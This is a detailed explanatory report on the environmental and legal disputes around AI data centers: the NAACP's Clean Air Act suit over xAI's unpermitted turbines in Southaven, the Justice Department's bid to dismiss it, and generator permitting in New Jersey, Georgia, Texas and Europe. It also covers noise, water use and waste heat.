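The first claim needs the least evidence because the plaintiffs only have to prove that the turbines are stationary and that no exemption applies. The other two depend on calculations of the turbines' potential emissions, which xAI can contest.

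The plaintiffs want the court to declare that xAI broke the law, stop the turbines until they have permits, and order pollution controls. They also seek penalties of up to $124,426 per day for each violation. The maximum penalty for a single violation lasting from August 1, 2025, when the first turbines arrived, to October 30, 2026 would be about $57 million. The money would go to the US Treasury, not to the NAACP or its members.

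To sue, an organization has to show that at least one of its members has suffered an injury that the court could remedy. The complaint describes several members who live nearby. A nurse who rents a home less than a mile from the turbines wears earplugs to sleep and worries about developing asthma. A couple live five and a half miles away, and one of them has been hospitalized for breathing problems. They use their garden less, invite relatives over less often, and have talked about leaving a home that has been in the family for more than 20 years.

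The complaint doesn't claim that the turbines made any of them ill, and it doesn't have to, because courts accept exposure to pollution, and the changes people make in their lives to avoid it, as an injury. A separate proposed class action also concerns the noise, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*.

On May 6 the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction to stop the turbines while the case continues. It argued that every day of operation does harm that money can't undo, and that turbines without pollution controls can emit ten times as much NOx as they should. The satellite study's inventory gives a similar ratio. The court scheduled a hearing for August 24. The satellite study found the NO2 hotspot larger than ever in August and September, so the turbines evidently kept running.

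### xAI's defense and the state's

xAI asked the court to dismiss the case on June 15. It argued that the turbines are mobile and therefore exempt, that the Clean Air Act doesn't give the NAACP a right to sue, and that citizen suits like this one are unconstitutional. It also argued that it had relied on the state.

The last argument has some moral force. xAI described its plans to the regulator, received a written answer, and kept the regulator informed as turbines arrived. A company should normally be able to trust such an answer. But xAI had just been through a dispute over the same kind of turbine in Memphis, so it knew that the exemption was contested. Bloomberg Law's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* reports that the NAACP also argues Mississippi had no authority to waive a federal requirement.

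Mississippi sided with xAI. In a letter, Governor Tate Reeves urged action to protect "vital state and national interests", and the state warned that shutting down the turbines would cause "an immediate and substantial disruption to the State's economy". In January 2026, Reeves had announced that xAI would invest more than $20 billion in a data center in Southaven, which he called the largest private investment in the state's history.

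Little of that investment depends directly on whether the temporary turbines needed permits. The permanent plant has its permit, and the NAACP isn't asking the court to cancel it. An injunction would reduce computing at Colossus 2 until xAI could replace the power or bring the turbines into compliance. That loss could still be large, because a permit takes months.

### The Justice Department tries to end the case

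Also on June 15, the federal government asked to join the lawsuit as a plaintiff and then dismiss all of it. The Department of Justice's *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) gives both policy and legal reasons.

The policy reasons are mainly about national security. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in a declaration that Grok is one of only three advanced models suitable for critical missions on Secret and Top Secret networks. He credited it with helping US forces strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours during a recent military operation. He wrote that many military tools would suffer severely if a shortage of power or computing kept the Pentagon from using and upgrading the model.

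This shows that the military values Grok. The passages quoted in the motion don't show how much of the military's use relies on Southaven, or whether xAI could protect that use by running its other customers' work elsewhere or more slowly.

However, the department argued that the judge shouldn't weigh any of this, because courts can't review the executive branch's decision not to enforce a law. If that's correct, the government could end a citizen suit against a factory with no military importance in the same way.

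The legal argument goes as follows:

1. The Clean Air Act allows the government to intervene in a citizen suit "as a matter of right at any time".
2. An intervenor gets the rights of an original party.
3. Under federal court rules, a plaintiff can drop a case without the judge's permission until the defendant files an answer or asks for summary judgment. xAI had done neither.
4. The government can therefore drop the case, including the NAACP's part of it, because the Act makes the government the main enforcer and private groups only a backup.

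The last step is the weak point. A party that joins a lawsuit can normally drop only its own claims. The Act also already sets out how the government can take over from private enforcers. A citizen suit over an emission standard can't go ahead if EPA or the state has sued the polluter and is "diligently prosecuting" the case. Letting the government block a suit without enforcing anything would make that condition rather pointless.

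As a fallback, the department argued that seeking penalties for the Treasury is part of the president's power to execute the laws under Article II of the Constitution. It relied partly on a 2023 Supreme Court case that allowed the government to dismiss a whistleblower's fraud suit. But the fraud statute explicitly lets the government dismiss such suits, and whistleblowers bring them in the government's name. The Clean Air Act has no such dismissal provision, and citizens who sue under it do so in their own names.

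The law firm Beveridge & Diamond calls the argument "novel" in *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits* and says it could give the government a powerful new tool. The Clean Water Act and several other environmental laws have similar provisions, so a government win would reach well beyond data centers.

The motion also had a technical problem. The Clean Air Act gives the right to intervene to EPA's administrator, but the Justice Department had filed for the United States. In July the department added Administrator Lee Zeldin, correcting what *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026) describes as an apparent mistake. The head of the agency that enforces the Act was then formally asking the court to throw out the case.

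### The ruling of October 19

By September, Judge Debra Brown hadn't ruled on the government's motion. The government treated the delay as a refusal and appealed on September 18 to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi. xAI supported the government's request to pause the case. In an October 12 brief, the company told the court that the military was using Grok to choose targets in an ongoing conflict, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). The Fifth Circuit refused to pause the case.

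On October 19, Brown let the EPA administrator join the case but held that the Act doesn't let the government dismiss it on its own, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). She also held that the September appeal was premature, and gave the government until October 23 to file a pleading if it wanted to take part.

On that day the government filed a claim against the NAACP. It asked Brown to declare that the suit can't proceed over the government's objection, according to Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026). Since she had rejected much the same argument four days earlier, the claim is probably most useful for preserving the issue for appeal.

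The Fifth Circuit may be more receptive to the Justice Department's view that citizen suits need the government's consent. To support that view, the department quoted a 2024 opinion by one of the court's judges, though the opinion was a dissent and isn't binding.

### The ruling of October 30

Eleven days after her first ruling, Brown denied xAI's own motion to dismiss. She held that the plaintiffs have a right to sue under the Act and that the turbines "are not 'mobile sources'" under Mississippi's federally approved air quality plan. She also held that citizen suits don't violate the Constitution, because citizen plaintiffs sue in their own name over harm to themselves and so aren't using the president's power.

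On the turbines, Brown consulted the federal rules that Mississippi's plan adopts. She accepted that the state had "fairly notified" xAI of its position but held that the court isn't bound by that position, according to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026). A company that relies on a state regulator's reading of a federally enforceable rule therefore takes the risk that the regulator is wrong.

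The ruling doesn't find xAI liable. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation. The NAACP still has to prove those claims, and xAI can still dispute how much the plant could emit and what the remedy should be.

Even so, xAI has lost its most important defense. Whether a turbine on a trailer is "mobile" is mostly a question of law, so new evidence is unlikely to change the answer. The company doesn't claim to have a permit for these turbines. Unless it finds another exemption or wins on appeal, it will struggle to defeat the claim that it needed a construction permit.

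Relying on the state could still reduce xAI's penalties. Courts must consider a violator's good faith when they set penalties under the Clean Air Act, and a written exemption from the regulator is about the best evidence of good faith a company could have, at least for the period before the NAACP's notice in February 2026. The exemption is weaker evidence for the turbines that xAI added afterwards.

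Abre' Connor of the NAACP called the ruling "another important victory". SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had not commented publicly by the start of November.

Delay benefits the company because, if most of the turbines without SCR are removed by July 2027 as planned, few would be left for a court to shut down in a final judgment after that date. The case would then mainly concern penalties and whether the next developer can rely on the same exemption.

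## Where else have on-site power plants gone up without a full air review?

xAI isn't the only company to have powered a data center without the usual air review, but very few others are known to have run a plant with no permit at all. A few developers started building while their applications were still pending. Many more, mostly in Texas, have a lawful permit of a kind that involves no public comment and little study of the site.

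These situations cause different amounts of pollution. Generators without a permit may have no enforceable emission limit, while engines that a company installs too early emit nothing until they run. A plant with a lightly reviewed permit can be clean or dirty, depending on its equipment.

### Running without a permit in New Jersey

The closest match to Southaven is in Vineland, New Jersey, about 40 miles from Philadelphia. DataOne runs a data center there that is due to supply AI computing to Microsoft. In August 2026 the news organization Floodlight flew a thermal drone beside the site and found 45 of its 62 gas generators running. *New Jersey says DataOne’s 62 generators are illegal* (Simon, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Environmental Protection confirmed it had never issued permits for the generators. DataOne had originally applied for a permit for more than 30 large gas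 engines, but the department found problems with the application, KQ2 reports.

In a letter obtained by Simon (2026) for *REVEALED*, DataOne told the department that the generators began arriving in July 2025 and that 16 were running by October. Another 16 started in early February, and all 62 had run by June 2026. The department says its inspectors didn't observe any generators on a visit in December 2025, when, by the company's account, 16 had been operating since October.

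The generators had run for a combined total of more than 46,000 hours when inspectors found them on July 29. Xiaomeng Jin, an environmental scientist at Rutgers University, estimates that they had emitted about 140 tons of NOx by then. New Jersey treats any site that could emit more than 25 tons a year as a major source. Jin and Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at EPA, both calculated that the generators could emit more than 1,500 tons a year at full use. The two figures are consistent, since 46,000 hours is about 8% of the time 62 generators could run in a year, and 140 tons is about 9% of 1,500. Both were calculated from technical data, not measured from the exhaust.

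In September the state fined DataOne $1.07 million, the largest fine it has issued against a data center. It gave the company 45 days to get permits for the generators or shut them down, and let the company keep running them in the meantime. The fine works out to about $7,600 per ton of NOx. The federal maximum for a single violation lasting from the end of October to the July inspection would be about $34 million.

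DataOne disagrees that its temporary generators needed permits, but says it will apply for them while it switches to fuel cells. It can also appeal to the department for a hearing, according to Hayes (2026), in *NJ fines data center $1 million for illegally powering facility*. DataOne seems to have relied on its own reading of the rules, whereas xAI at least had a letter from its regulator.

### Building before the permit in Georgia

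VoltaGrid, a Houston company that builds power plants for data centers, wants to run 33 gas engines in Covington, Georgia, about 40 miles east of Atlanta. The 90 MW plant would supply a neighboring data center owned by another company, Serverfarm, which also planned 37 diesel backup generators. Both companies had applied for air permits, and Georgia requires a permit before construction begins.

On June 19, 2026, a neighbor photographed at least six gas engines already in place. Aerial photographs six days later showed at least eight, along with 36 of the diesel generators, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Groups alert Georgia regulators to unpermitted construction of pop-up power plant* (2026). The law center and two local groups asked the state's Environmental Protection Division to step in.

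The division sent both companies violation notices on July 2, the day after The Atlanta Journal-Constitution published a story about the site. The division also ordered VoltaGrid to stop building (Kann, 2026, *Georgia agency orders data center’s ‘pop-up’ power plant to halt construction*). Serverfarm replied that it had acted "in careful consultation" with the authorities and had not run any of its generators. Both companies later told regulators they had thought they could assemble the machines as long as they didn't connect them to fuel or power systems.

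That explanation isn't absurd, because an engine with no fuel doesn't pollute. But a permit review can change how many engines a company may install and where they go, and regulators may find it harder to insist on changes once the engines are in place. EPA's proposal to allow more construction before a permit is issued probably wouldn't have covered this case, because these companies had gone as far as installing the engines.

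At the end of September, the state published settlements in which VoltaGrid agreed to pay $11,500 and Serverfarm, whose site had the backup generators, $31,000 (Swartz, *State fines companies for ‘pop-up’ power plants for data center*, 2026). Some coverage gives the total as $41,500, but the two fines add up to $42,500. Georgia law allows fines of up to $25,000 a day (WSB-TV, *Data center, “pop-up” power plant fined just $41,500 after starting without permit*, 2026), so the two companies' total is less than the maximum for two days of a single violation.

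Maurice Carter, who leads the local group Sustainable Newton, doesn't think the fines will deter anyone but considers the revised permit a win. The permit treats the power plant and the data center as one source instead of two small ones, and it lets VoltaGrid run at most 30 of its 33 engines at a time. Patrick Anderson, a lawyer at the Southern Environmental Law Center, told WSB-TV that the revised approach cut emissions by about 20% from the original proposal. Running 30 engines instead of 33 would account for about half of that reduction.

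Carter credits Georgia's public comment process. The state had issued a draft permit in March, and Carter says it would have become final then if nobody had been able to object. EPA has proposed dropping the federal minimum for public participation in minor-source permits, which would leave that process up to the state.

The plant may face another obstacle because Georgia's Public Service Commission, which regulates utilities, voted unanimously to hold hearings on whether the arrangement is legal (Kann, 2026, *Regulators to decide if Georgia law allows data center’s pop-up gas power*). The dispute is about who may generate and distribute electricity in Georgia, not air pollution.

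### How Texas permits a plant without reviewing the site

Texas has a much faster system, and developers don't have to break any rules to use it. Hester (2026), in *The Great Power Secession*, describes it as a ladder with three rungs:

- **Permit by rule.** The state has written a general rule for small, common sources. Data centers use it for emergency diesels, sometimes dozens of engines totaling more than 150 MW at one site.
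- **Standard permit.** The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) adopted one for power generators in 2007 and added a version for gas engines in January 2025. A company registers its plant under the permit and can have approval within weeks.
- **Full review.** A major source goes through the federal process, with modelling, public comment and best available control technology.

Permits by rule and standard permits save time because the state reviews a type of equipment once instead of reviewing each site. The public could comment on the standard permit when TCEQ adopted it, but neighbors of a new plant get no individual notice when a company registers under it, and they can't ask for a hearing.

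The company also doesn't have to do the environmental studies required of a major source, such as modelling how its exhaust affects the local air. A general permit can work well for gas stations, which are much alike, but it is a poor fit for sixty diesel engines, because their effect on the air depends on how many there are and how close people live.

Texas has no state law on where power plants may go and no general requirement for environmental impact reviews, so the air permit is the main state approval an off-grid plant needs. A developer who gets a standard permit avoids most of the scrutiny that other states spread over several proceedings.

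Misae Gas Power applied on December 23 to install 206 gas generators, totaling 519 MW, at a data center outside San Antonio, and TCEQ granted the permit 22 days later, on January 14, The Texas Tribune reports. The permit allows 10 tons of formaldehyde a year, the federal threshold for a major source of a single toxic pollutant. The plant seems unlikely to have had a full review, since a federal major-source permit normally requires a 30-day comment period. However, Hester cites what appears to be the same plant as an example of a fast one.

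### Who uses the shortcut

At least 38 Texas data centers have received minor permits for on-site power since 2024, according to Floodlight's *Planned Texas data centers could emit more greenhouse gases than many countries* (2026). The permits cover more than 2,100 backup diesel generators and allow nearly 2,500 tons of NOx a year, or about 1.2 tons per generator. A 2.5 MW Tier 2 diesel generator would emit 1.2 tons in roughly 70 hours. If Texas operators run their generators as little as Virginia's do, actual emissions are probably well below the permitted total.

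More than half of the 38 data centers gave regulators NOx estimates just under a threshold for stricter review. A CyrusOne site in Whitney estimated 249.1 tons against a threshold of 250, and a Vantage site near San Antonio got permission for 99.8 tons against a threshold of 100. The law lets companies limit their operating hours to stay below a threshold, so these estimates aren't evidence of cheating. But a small error in an estimate, or an engine left out of it, could mean that a site classified as a minor source is actually a major one.

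Gas plants use standard permits too. The Environmental Integrity Project, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter enforcement, found standard permits at 25 of about 130 proposed gas plants in Texas, according to DeSmog's *In Texas, AI Gold Rush Helps Spur Demand*. Not all of the 130 would serve data centers. Some of the largest gas projects for data centers have major-source permits, including one near Amarillo with 90 turbines.

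TCEQ told Floodlight that it issues only permits that comply with state and federal rules, including those on public participation. It said it carried out more than 100,000 investigations in 2025 and takes few enforcement actions because most companies comply. Kathryn Guerra, a former TCEQ employee now at the advocacy group Public Citizen, says the agency has a backlog of more than 1,400 enforcement cases and resolved 39 of them in the past year.

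The agency's defense is reasonable for plants that really are minor sources. But its critics mainly dispute that some of these plants are minor sources, and a count of investigations doesn't show whether they are.

### The OpenAI site in Abilene

The Stargate data center in Abilene, which the developer Crusoe is building for OpenAI, has ten gas turbines totaling 360 MW and 62 backup diesel generators. Crusoe got approval for all of them in 2024 through permits by rule and standard permits. Together they may emit 1,000 tons of air pollutants a year, not counting greenhouse gases. The site can still count as a minor source because the 250-ton threshold applies to each pollutant separately.

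Omaira Garcia, whose house is about 500 yards from the power plant, says no one told her about the data center until well after construction began. Buckheit told Floodlight that permits by rule were meant for an operator who wants one or three backup generators, and that with 62, "maybe the scale is wrong here".

The Abilene turbines emit little NOx despite the light review. All ten have SCR, and tests of seven found about 0.02 kg of NOx per MWh. At that rate, 360 MW running all year would emit about 70 short tons, far below the threshold. At the average rate for turbines without SCR in Southaven, the same plant would emit about 1,600 tons. Crusoe says it will use the Abilene turbines only for backup, which would reduce their emissions further.

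The expansion strengthens the case against the permits. A year after getting the minor permits, Crusoe applied to add 41 turbines and 18 diesel engines. If the new turbines are the same size and as clean as the old ones, all 51 running all year would emit about 355 short tons of NOx, enough to make the site a major source. Buckheit argues that the project should have had a single permit from the start, and that dividing it may violate EPA's policy on counting related equipment together.

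James Doty, who worked at TCEQ for nearly 30 years, doubts that the expansion was a last-minute decision. He may well be right, but his suspicion doesn't prove what the developer planned in 2024. Internal plans, contracts or turbine orders from that year would be much better evidence.

Crusoe did apply for a major permit for the expansion, so the new turbines must have the best available controls and the public can comment on them. Garcia learned about the application from Floodlight's reporters. By then the first ten turbines were built, and Guerra expects the state to approve the rest.

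### The lawsuit in San Antonio

On September 21, 2026, the Environmental Integrity Project, the Sierra Club and Public Citizen filed a federal lawsuit over two data center campuses in San Antonio, according to the Environmental Integrity Project's *Environmental Groups Sue Illegal Data Center Power Plant Projects in San Antonio* (2026). Vantage develops the data centers, and VoltaGrid, the company from the Covington case, owns the gas plants that power them.

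The groups made their case in a July notice, described in the Environmental Integrity Project's *Environmental Groups Take Legal Action Against Illegal Data Center and Power Plant*. In 2024 and 2025 the companies obtained four minor-source permits for 423 MW of gas-fired capacity and 151 backup diesel generators. The groups estimate that these projects could emit about 5,600 tons of NOx and more than 70 tons of formaldehyde a year, and argue that they therefore needed major-source permits before construction began. San Antonio's air already violates the federal ozone limit, so a major source there would have to meet especially strict rules.

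The plants will probably emit much less than the potential figure. To produce all 5,600 tons, the gas plants would have to emit about 1.4 kg per MWh even if they ran all year, three times the rate of Southaven's turbines without SCR. The diesels account for part of the total, but the groups probably also assumed little or no pollution control on the gas plants. That may be legally correct. The groups say the permits don't require controls or monitoring or limit operating hours, and voluntary controls don't normally reduce a plant's potential to emit.

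Mary Greene of the Environmental Integrity Project calls the permits "permits on paper" in Inside Climate News' *Environmental Groups Contest Texas Data Centers’ Air Pollution*. If the court finds that they do contain enforceable limits, the groups' case will be a lot weaker.

The other big issue is whether to count the equipment together. Wayne D'Angelo, a lawyer who isn't involved in the case, told Inside Climate News that companies can't count generators from the same project separately to stay below the threshold. But Vantage and VoltaGrid are separate companies, and under EPA's 2018 test their equipment counts as one source only if one of them controls the other's compliance. Their contracts could decide this issue. Georgia required a single permit for VoltaGrid's plant and the data center next to it, which helps the groups' argument but doesn't bind a Texas court.

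The groups might not need to win that point, because each gas plant could be a major source by itself unless it has very good controls that the state can enforce. If each campus has half of the gas capacity and runs it all year, its plant would have to emit less than 0.05 kg of NOx per MWh to stay below 100 tons a year. Southaven's turbines with SCR average about 0.04 kg.

David Spence, a law professor at the University of Texas, thinks such plants are probably major sources unless they run very little. He is likely right about most of them, but a plant with good pollution controls could be an exception.

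Vantage said in July that it had "worked closely with the appropriate regulatory agencies" and was committed to complying with the law. It declined to discuss pending legal matters, and VoltaGrid didn't respond to reporters. According to the notice, construction and operation had gone on for more than two years. The maximum federal penalty for one violation of that length would be over $90 million, though courts can impose much less.

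### How Ireland and the United Kingdom do it

Ireland and the United Kingdom avoid part of this argument because their main permit threshold depends on the size of the equipment, not its expected emissions. Under the European Union's Industrial Emissions Directive, an installation needs a permit if its engines, turbines and boilers can together burn fuel at a rate of 50 MW or more. The UK kept this rule after leaving the EU. Backup generators count towards the total even if they rarely run.

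A 2.5 MW diesel engine that turns 40% of its fuel's energy into electricity burns 6.25 MW of fuel, so eight of them reach the threshold. A data center with fifty would be at more than six times the threshold. Promising to run each engine for only 100 hours wouldn't bring it below the threshold, although such a promise can bring a data center below the threshold used in the United States.

Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency and England's Environment Agency handle these applications, and the public can comment before the agencies decide. Smaller sites are subject to lighter rules for combustion plants between 1 and 50 MW.

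A permit doesn't guarantee clean engines, though. Emergency generators that run for less than 500 hours a year are generally exempt from the numerical emission limits, and England's regulator has accepted new backup diesels that meet roughly the US Tier 2 standard. People living near a British data center are more likely to hear about its generators in advance, but the engines may be much like those in Virginia.

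### How common is this?

| Situation | Documented cases | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|
| Ran with no permit | xAI's two sites, DataOne in New Jersey | Aerial and thermal photographs |
| Built before the permit | VoltaGrid and Serverfarm in Georgia | A neighbor's photographs |
| Minor permit with little review | At least 38 data centers in Texas | Reporters' search of permit records |

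Lightly reviewed permits are the most common of the three. Texas and Virginia both issue them. According to the Sierra Club, Virginia approved nearly 2,000 generators for extended use without inviting public comment. The Texas total may be high partly because reporters searched that state's records thoroughly.

The other two rows are minimum counts because the United States has no national register of generators at data centers, and a plant that never applied for a permit won't appear in any state's permit files. Private databases help but are also incomplete. Global Energy Monitor's count can miss small plants, and the Environmental Integrity Project's count of at least 74 gas plants being built for data centers doesn't cover sites that have only backup diesels.

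Large fleets of unpermitted turbines are probably rare, because they are loud, hot and visible from the air. Building before a permit is issued could be much more common, since it may last only a few weeks and leaves little trace afterward. Finding it would mean comparing construction dates with permit dates at hundreds of sites, using satellite photographs or building records.

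## What is known about noise, water use and waste heat?

Data centers also make noise, use water and release heat, and air permits normally limit none of these. Researchers have studied these effects much less than air pollution. Most noise readings come from residents, officials and reporters, and the best water figures come from utility bills. The first direct measurements of warmer air downwind of data centers date from 2025.

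### Where the noise comes from

Gas turbines whine and rumble for as long as they generate power. Diesel generators are loud but rarely run. Cooling fans run day and night, and each one makes a tone that depends on its blades and speed:

frequency in hertz (Hz) = blades × revolutions per minute / 60

A six-blade fan at 1,180 revolutions per minute hums at 118 Hz. *Noise Emissions from Hyperscale AI Data Centers* (Bray and Dominici, 2026), a Harvard review, describes how consultants found this tone in broadcast audio of a North Dakota data center and worked out which kind of fan probably made it. Transformers add a hum at 120 Hz, twice the frequency of the North American grid.

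The decibel (dB) scale is logarithmic. An increase of 10 dB means ten times as much sound energy, which people hear as roughly twice as loud. Thirty identical turbines are therefore about 15 dB louder than one. In open air, the level falls by about 6 dB each time the distance from a small source doubles.

Most noise limits use A-weighted decibels, or dB(A), which discount low frequencies because the ear is less sensitive to them. The weighting lowers the reading for a 100 Hz hum by about 19 dB. But low frequencies also travel farthest and most easily bend around barriers and pass through walls, so a site can meet its limit and still cause an audible hum in nearby bedrooms. Bray and Dominici want researchers to keep using dB(A), since nearly all health studies do, but also to take C-weighted readings, which discount low frequencies much less, and to check for individual tones.

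### How loud it gets near data centers

Bray and Dominici found no peer-reviewed study that measured the noise of a named US hyperscale data center with calibrated instruments. These are some of the readings they collected:

| Site | Level, dB(A) | Who took the readings |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's turbines, Southaven | 39 to 70 | The mayor |
| xAI's turbines, Southaven | 42 to 65 | A local television station |
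| Amazon, Great Oak, Virginia | 58 to 65, then 48 to 55 with new fans | Mainly residents |
| Vantage, Sterling, Virginia | 51 to 53 | A county supervisor |
| Microsoft, Kemps Creek, Australia | 52 to 58, at 20 to 60 metres from a generator | Consultants working for Microsoft |

Only the Australian measurements came from calibrated professional equipment, and the generator measured there was running without a load. The other measurements may include traffic noise and were taken at different distances and times, so they can't show which company is noisiest. People also tend to measure noise where somebody has complained, which leaves out quiet sites.

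Great Oak is the most informative case, because residents took readings before and after Amazon changed the fans. The change cost about $30 million, by a community estimate, and reduced the noise by about 10 dB, or 90% of the sound energy. Residents still recorded tones between 70 and 130 Hz. A German standard treats a gap of about 20 dB between the C-weighted and A-weighted levels as a sign that dB(A) leaves out too much low-frequency sound. At Great Oak the gap was only about 5 to 15 dB, judging by the published averages, so a regulator who relied on that test could have missed the tones.

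Computer models can estimate noise before a site opens, but they need a realistic sound source. *FDTD Model of Noise Pollution from an AI Data Center* (Buxton, 2026) simulated a 100 Hz sound spreading from a site under construction in Beaver County, Pennsylvania. In the simulation, steep ground facing the site got more noise than expected from distance alone, while places behind the ridges got much less. When the air was warmer higher up, as it is on many nights, sound bent back down, which added 2 to 3 dB in places.

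Buxton assumed a noise level of 100 dB at 10 metres. On flat, open ground, that would fall to 60 dB at 1 km, or about 41 dB(A) when weighted for human hearing. If the real equipment is 10 dB quieter, every predicted level drops by 10 dB, so the model predicts where the noise would go better than how loud it would be.

### Sleep and the heart

The World Health Organization recommends keeping outdoor noise at night below 40 dB(A), averaged over a year. The readings in Sterling were under the county's limit of 55 dB(A), but if the turbines are that loud all night and traffic didn't inflate the readings, neighbors are exposed to noise well above the recommended level.

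Noise can disturb sleep and raise heart rate and blood pressure. Long-term studies also link it to hypertension and heart disease. Nearly all of that evidence comes from roads, railways and aircraft, whose noise comes and goes. The steady hum of a data center may disturb sleep less than a passing plane does, or it may disturb sleep more because it is continuous.

Studies of low-frequency noise consistently find that it annoys people, but the evidence that it harms sleep is weaker. Bray and Dominici found no studies of how noise from data centers affects health. Harm to sleep is plausible and is consistent with residents' reports of sleepless nights. Harm to the heart is a reasonable hypothesis, but there is no direct evidence for it yet.

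A good study would also need to account for residents' attitudes. People who think a developer treated them unfairly tend to find the same noise more annoying. Their annoyance is still real, but quieter fans might not remove all of it.

### The Southaven noise lawsuits

On June 8, 2026, three Southaven residents sued xAI, SpaceX and MZX Tech in federal court over noise from the turbine plant. Jason Haley, Preston Herrington and Taylor Logsdon are leaders of the Safe and Sound Coalition, a local group that opposes xAI's operations. They want to represent other residents too, and they say in their complaint that more than 10,000 people live in the affected area, the Mississippi Free Press reports.

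Residents allege "near-constant noise, vibrations and other nuisance-level harms" from xAI's operations, with noise levels above 70 dB(A) at homes' property lines. They say the noise has disrupted their sleep, caused headaches and ringing in the ears, and lowered property values. According to the Memphis Flyer, they also allege that it breaks the city's noise ordinance and that xAI's attempts to reduce it haven't worked. The mayor has said that xAI is complying with the city's requests to cut the noise, but residents dispute that it is.

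The plaintiffs seek compensation, punitive damages and a court order to reduce the noise. They are suing for nuisance, which broadly means interfering unreasonably with other people's use of their property. They can win without proving that the turbines made anyone ill or lacked an air permit. They may have more trouble showing that thousands of households belong in one case, since the noise at each house depends on distance, terrain and wind.

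xAI and SpaceX asked the court to throw out several of the claims, which they say rest on "flawed legal theories" and don't justify discovery, the stage when each side must hand over evidence, according to Law360. Discovery could matter a lot here. The companies may have their own sound measurements and records of when each turbine ran, which would be far better evidence than readings from residents' meters.

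Residents of southern Memphis filed a second proposed class action in Tennessee on September 23. They allege noise from the data centers as well as the turbines, and say that dust and ash have landed on their properties, according to *Memphis Area Data Center Nuisance, Environmental Harm and Injuries Litigation*, a page by Lieff Cabraser, one of the law firms that brought the case. The firm is looking for more clients.

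### Three ways to count water

A data center's water use can mean three different amounts. Withdrawal is the water it takes from a utility, well or river. Consumption is the part that doesn't return to the local supply, mostly because it evaporates. Discharge is what goes down the drain:

withdrawal = evaporation + discharge

In a cooling tower, some water evaporates and carries heat away. Minerals build up in the remaining water, so the operator has to drain some of it and replace it. If the operator lets the minerals reach four times their original concentration, about a quarter of the water is drained and three-quarters evaporates, ignoring leaks and storage.

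Utility bills measure how much water a site withdraws. When xAI announced Colossus 1, projections put its water use at more than 1 million gallons a day. Its highest billed use in 2025 was about 381,000 gallons a day, between August 3 and September 4, according to The Daily Memphian's *What a year's worth of xAI power bills tell us* (2025). The Waterways Journal gives 1.3 million gallons a day, but the bills are better evidence. If the site discharged a quarter of the billed water, or about 95,000 gallons a day, the other 286,000 evaporated, though xAI's actual split may be different.

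Evaporating all 381,000 gallons would remove only about 40 MW of heat, much less than a site with a 150 MW grid connection can produce. Colossus 1 therefore probably removes most of its heat with dry cooling, which saves water but needs more fans.

### When the local supply is strained

An amount of water that would be trivial in one city can seriously burden another. Google's data centers in The Dalles, Oregon, a city of 16,000, used 355 million gallons of water in 2021, or about 970,000 a day. That was roughly a quarter of the city's total, according to Fortune (2026). The figure became public only after the city sued a newspaper that had requested it, and Google paid for the lawsuit.

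Colossus 1 used less than half as much water at its peak, in a city with nearly forty times as many people. If Memphis uses as much water per person as The Dalles does without Google, the data center's peak was about a third of 1% of the city's total. That is unlikely to strain the city's supply as a whole, but a citywide share is little guide to the effect on any particular well.

Annual totals can also miss shortages, because a town with enough water over the year may still be unable to deliver enough on a hot day. A utility has to build pipes, pumps and treatment plants for the day of highest demand, and data centers that cool by evaporation need the most water in hot weather, when other customers do too. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026), a study of US public water systems, describes the capacity to meet this peak demand as an emerging bottleneck for data centers.

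The evidence from Newton County, Georgia, consists of complaints from residents near a Meta data center. They reported that their private wells were disrupted and that sediment clogged their appliances, and some families had to haul water. Construction can disturb groundwater, but drought, old pumps and other users can cause similar problems. Water levels recorded in the same wells before, during and after construction would help identify the cause.

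Figures for water discharge are much harder to find than those for withdrawal. Mississippi has alleged that an xAI subsidiary started building a data center in Southaven without the required water permits, and the company is cooperating to resolve the matter, according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceXAI Started Southaven Data Center Construction Without Water Permits, Mississippi Alleges* (2026). Water permits for construction usually cover muddy runoff and damage to streams or wetlands, so the allegation probably isn't about cooling water.

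### xAI's unfinished recycling plant

xAI promised Memphis a plant that would clean municipal wastewater for cooling, so that Colossus wouldn't need drinking water from the Memphis Sand Aquifer. The company broke ground in October 2025 and planned to open the plant in late 2026, with a capacity of 13 million gallons a day. That is 34 times the peak use of Colossus 1 in 2025, enough for a great deal of expansion or for other industrial users.

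xAI stopped work on its water recycling plant in April 2026, a month after its chief executive had promoted the project, according to E&E News' *XAI sidelines major water reuse project as IPO looms*. Elon Musk said xAI first had to finish Colossus 2 and make it "extremely stable", according to Hardiman's *Elon Musk gives timeline on water recycling plant*. Colossus 1 kept using drinking water in the meantime.

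The company later committed to restarting work on the wastewater-treatment plant by the end of March 2027, according to Wastewater Digest. In November 2026, city officials confirmed that construction will resume in January 2027 (The Daily Memphian's *After delays, officials confirm construction of SpaceXSI’s wastewater-treatment plant will resume*). About eight months of the original schedule remained when work stopped, so the plant probably won't open before autumn 2027.

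The head of the city's utility told council members that the plant's cost had risen from $80 million to around $200 million. According to the Memphis Flyer, the Memphis conservation group Protect Our Aquifer found that Anthropic will pay close to $1.25 billion a month to use Colossus 1. Five days of that income would cover the plant, so xAI can probably afford it. The group also found that xAI pays 19 cents per 100 gallons of water, while regular customers pay 32 cents, which gives the company less reason to build the plant quickly.

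Recycling would replace water from the aquifer with treated wastewater. This would benefit the drinking water supply but wouldn't reduce the amount of water that evaporates.

### Warmer air in Phoenix

Nearly all the electricity a data center uses ends up as heat, which its cooling system releases outdoors. In the summer and fall of 2025, researchers at Arizona State University mounted temperature sensors on cars and drove them around four data centers of 36 to 169 MW in the Phoenix area. They used several cars to measure air temperature upwind and downwind at the same time.

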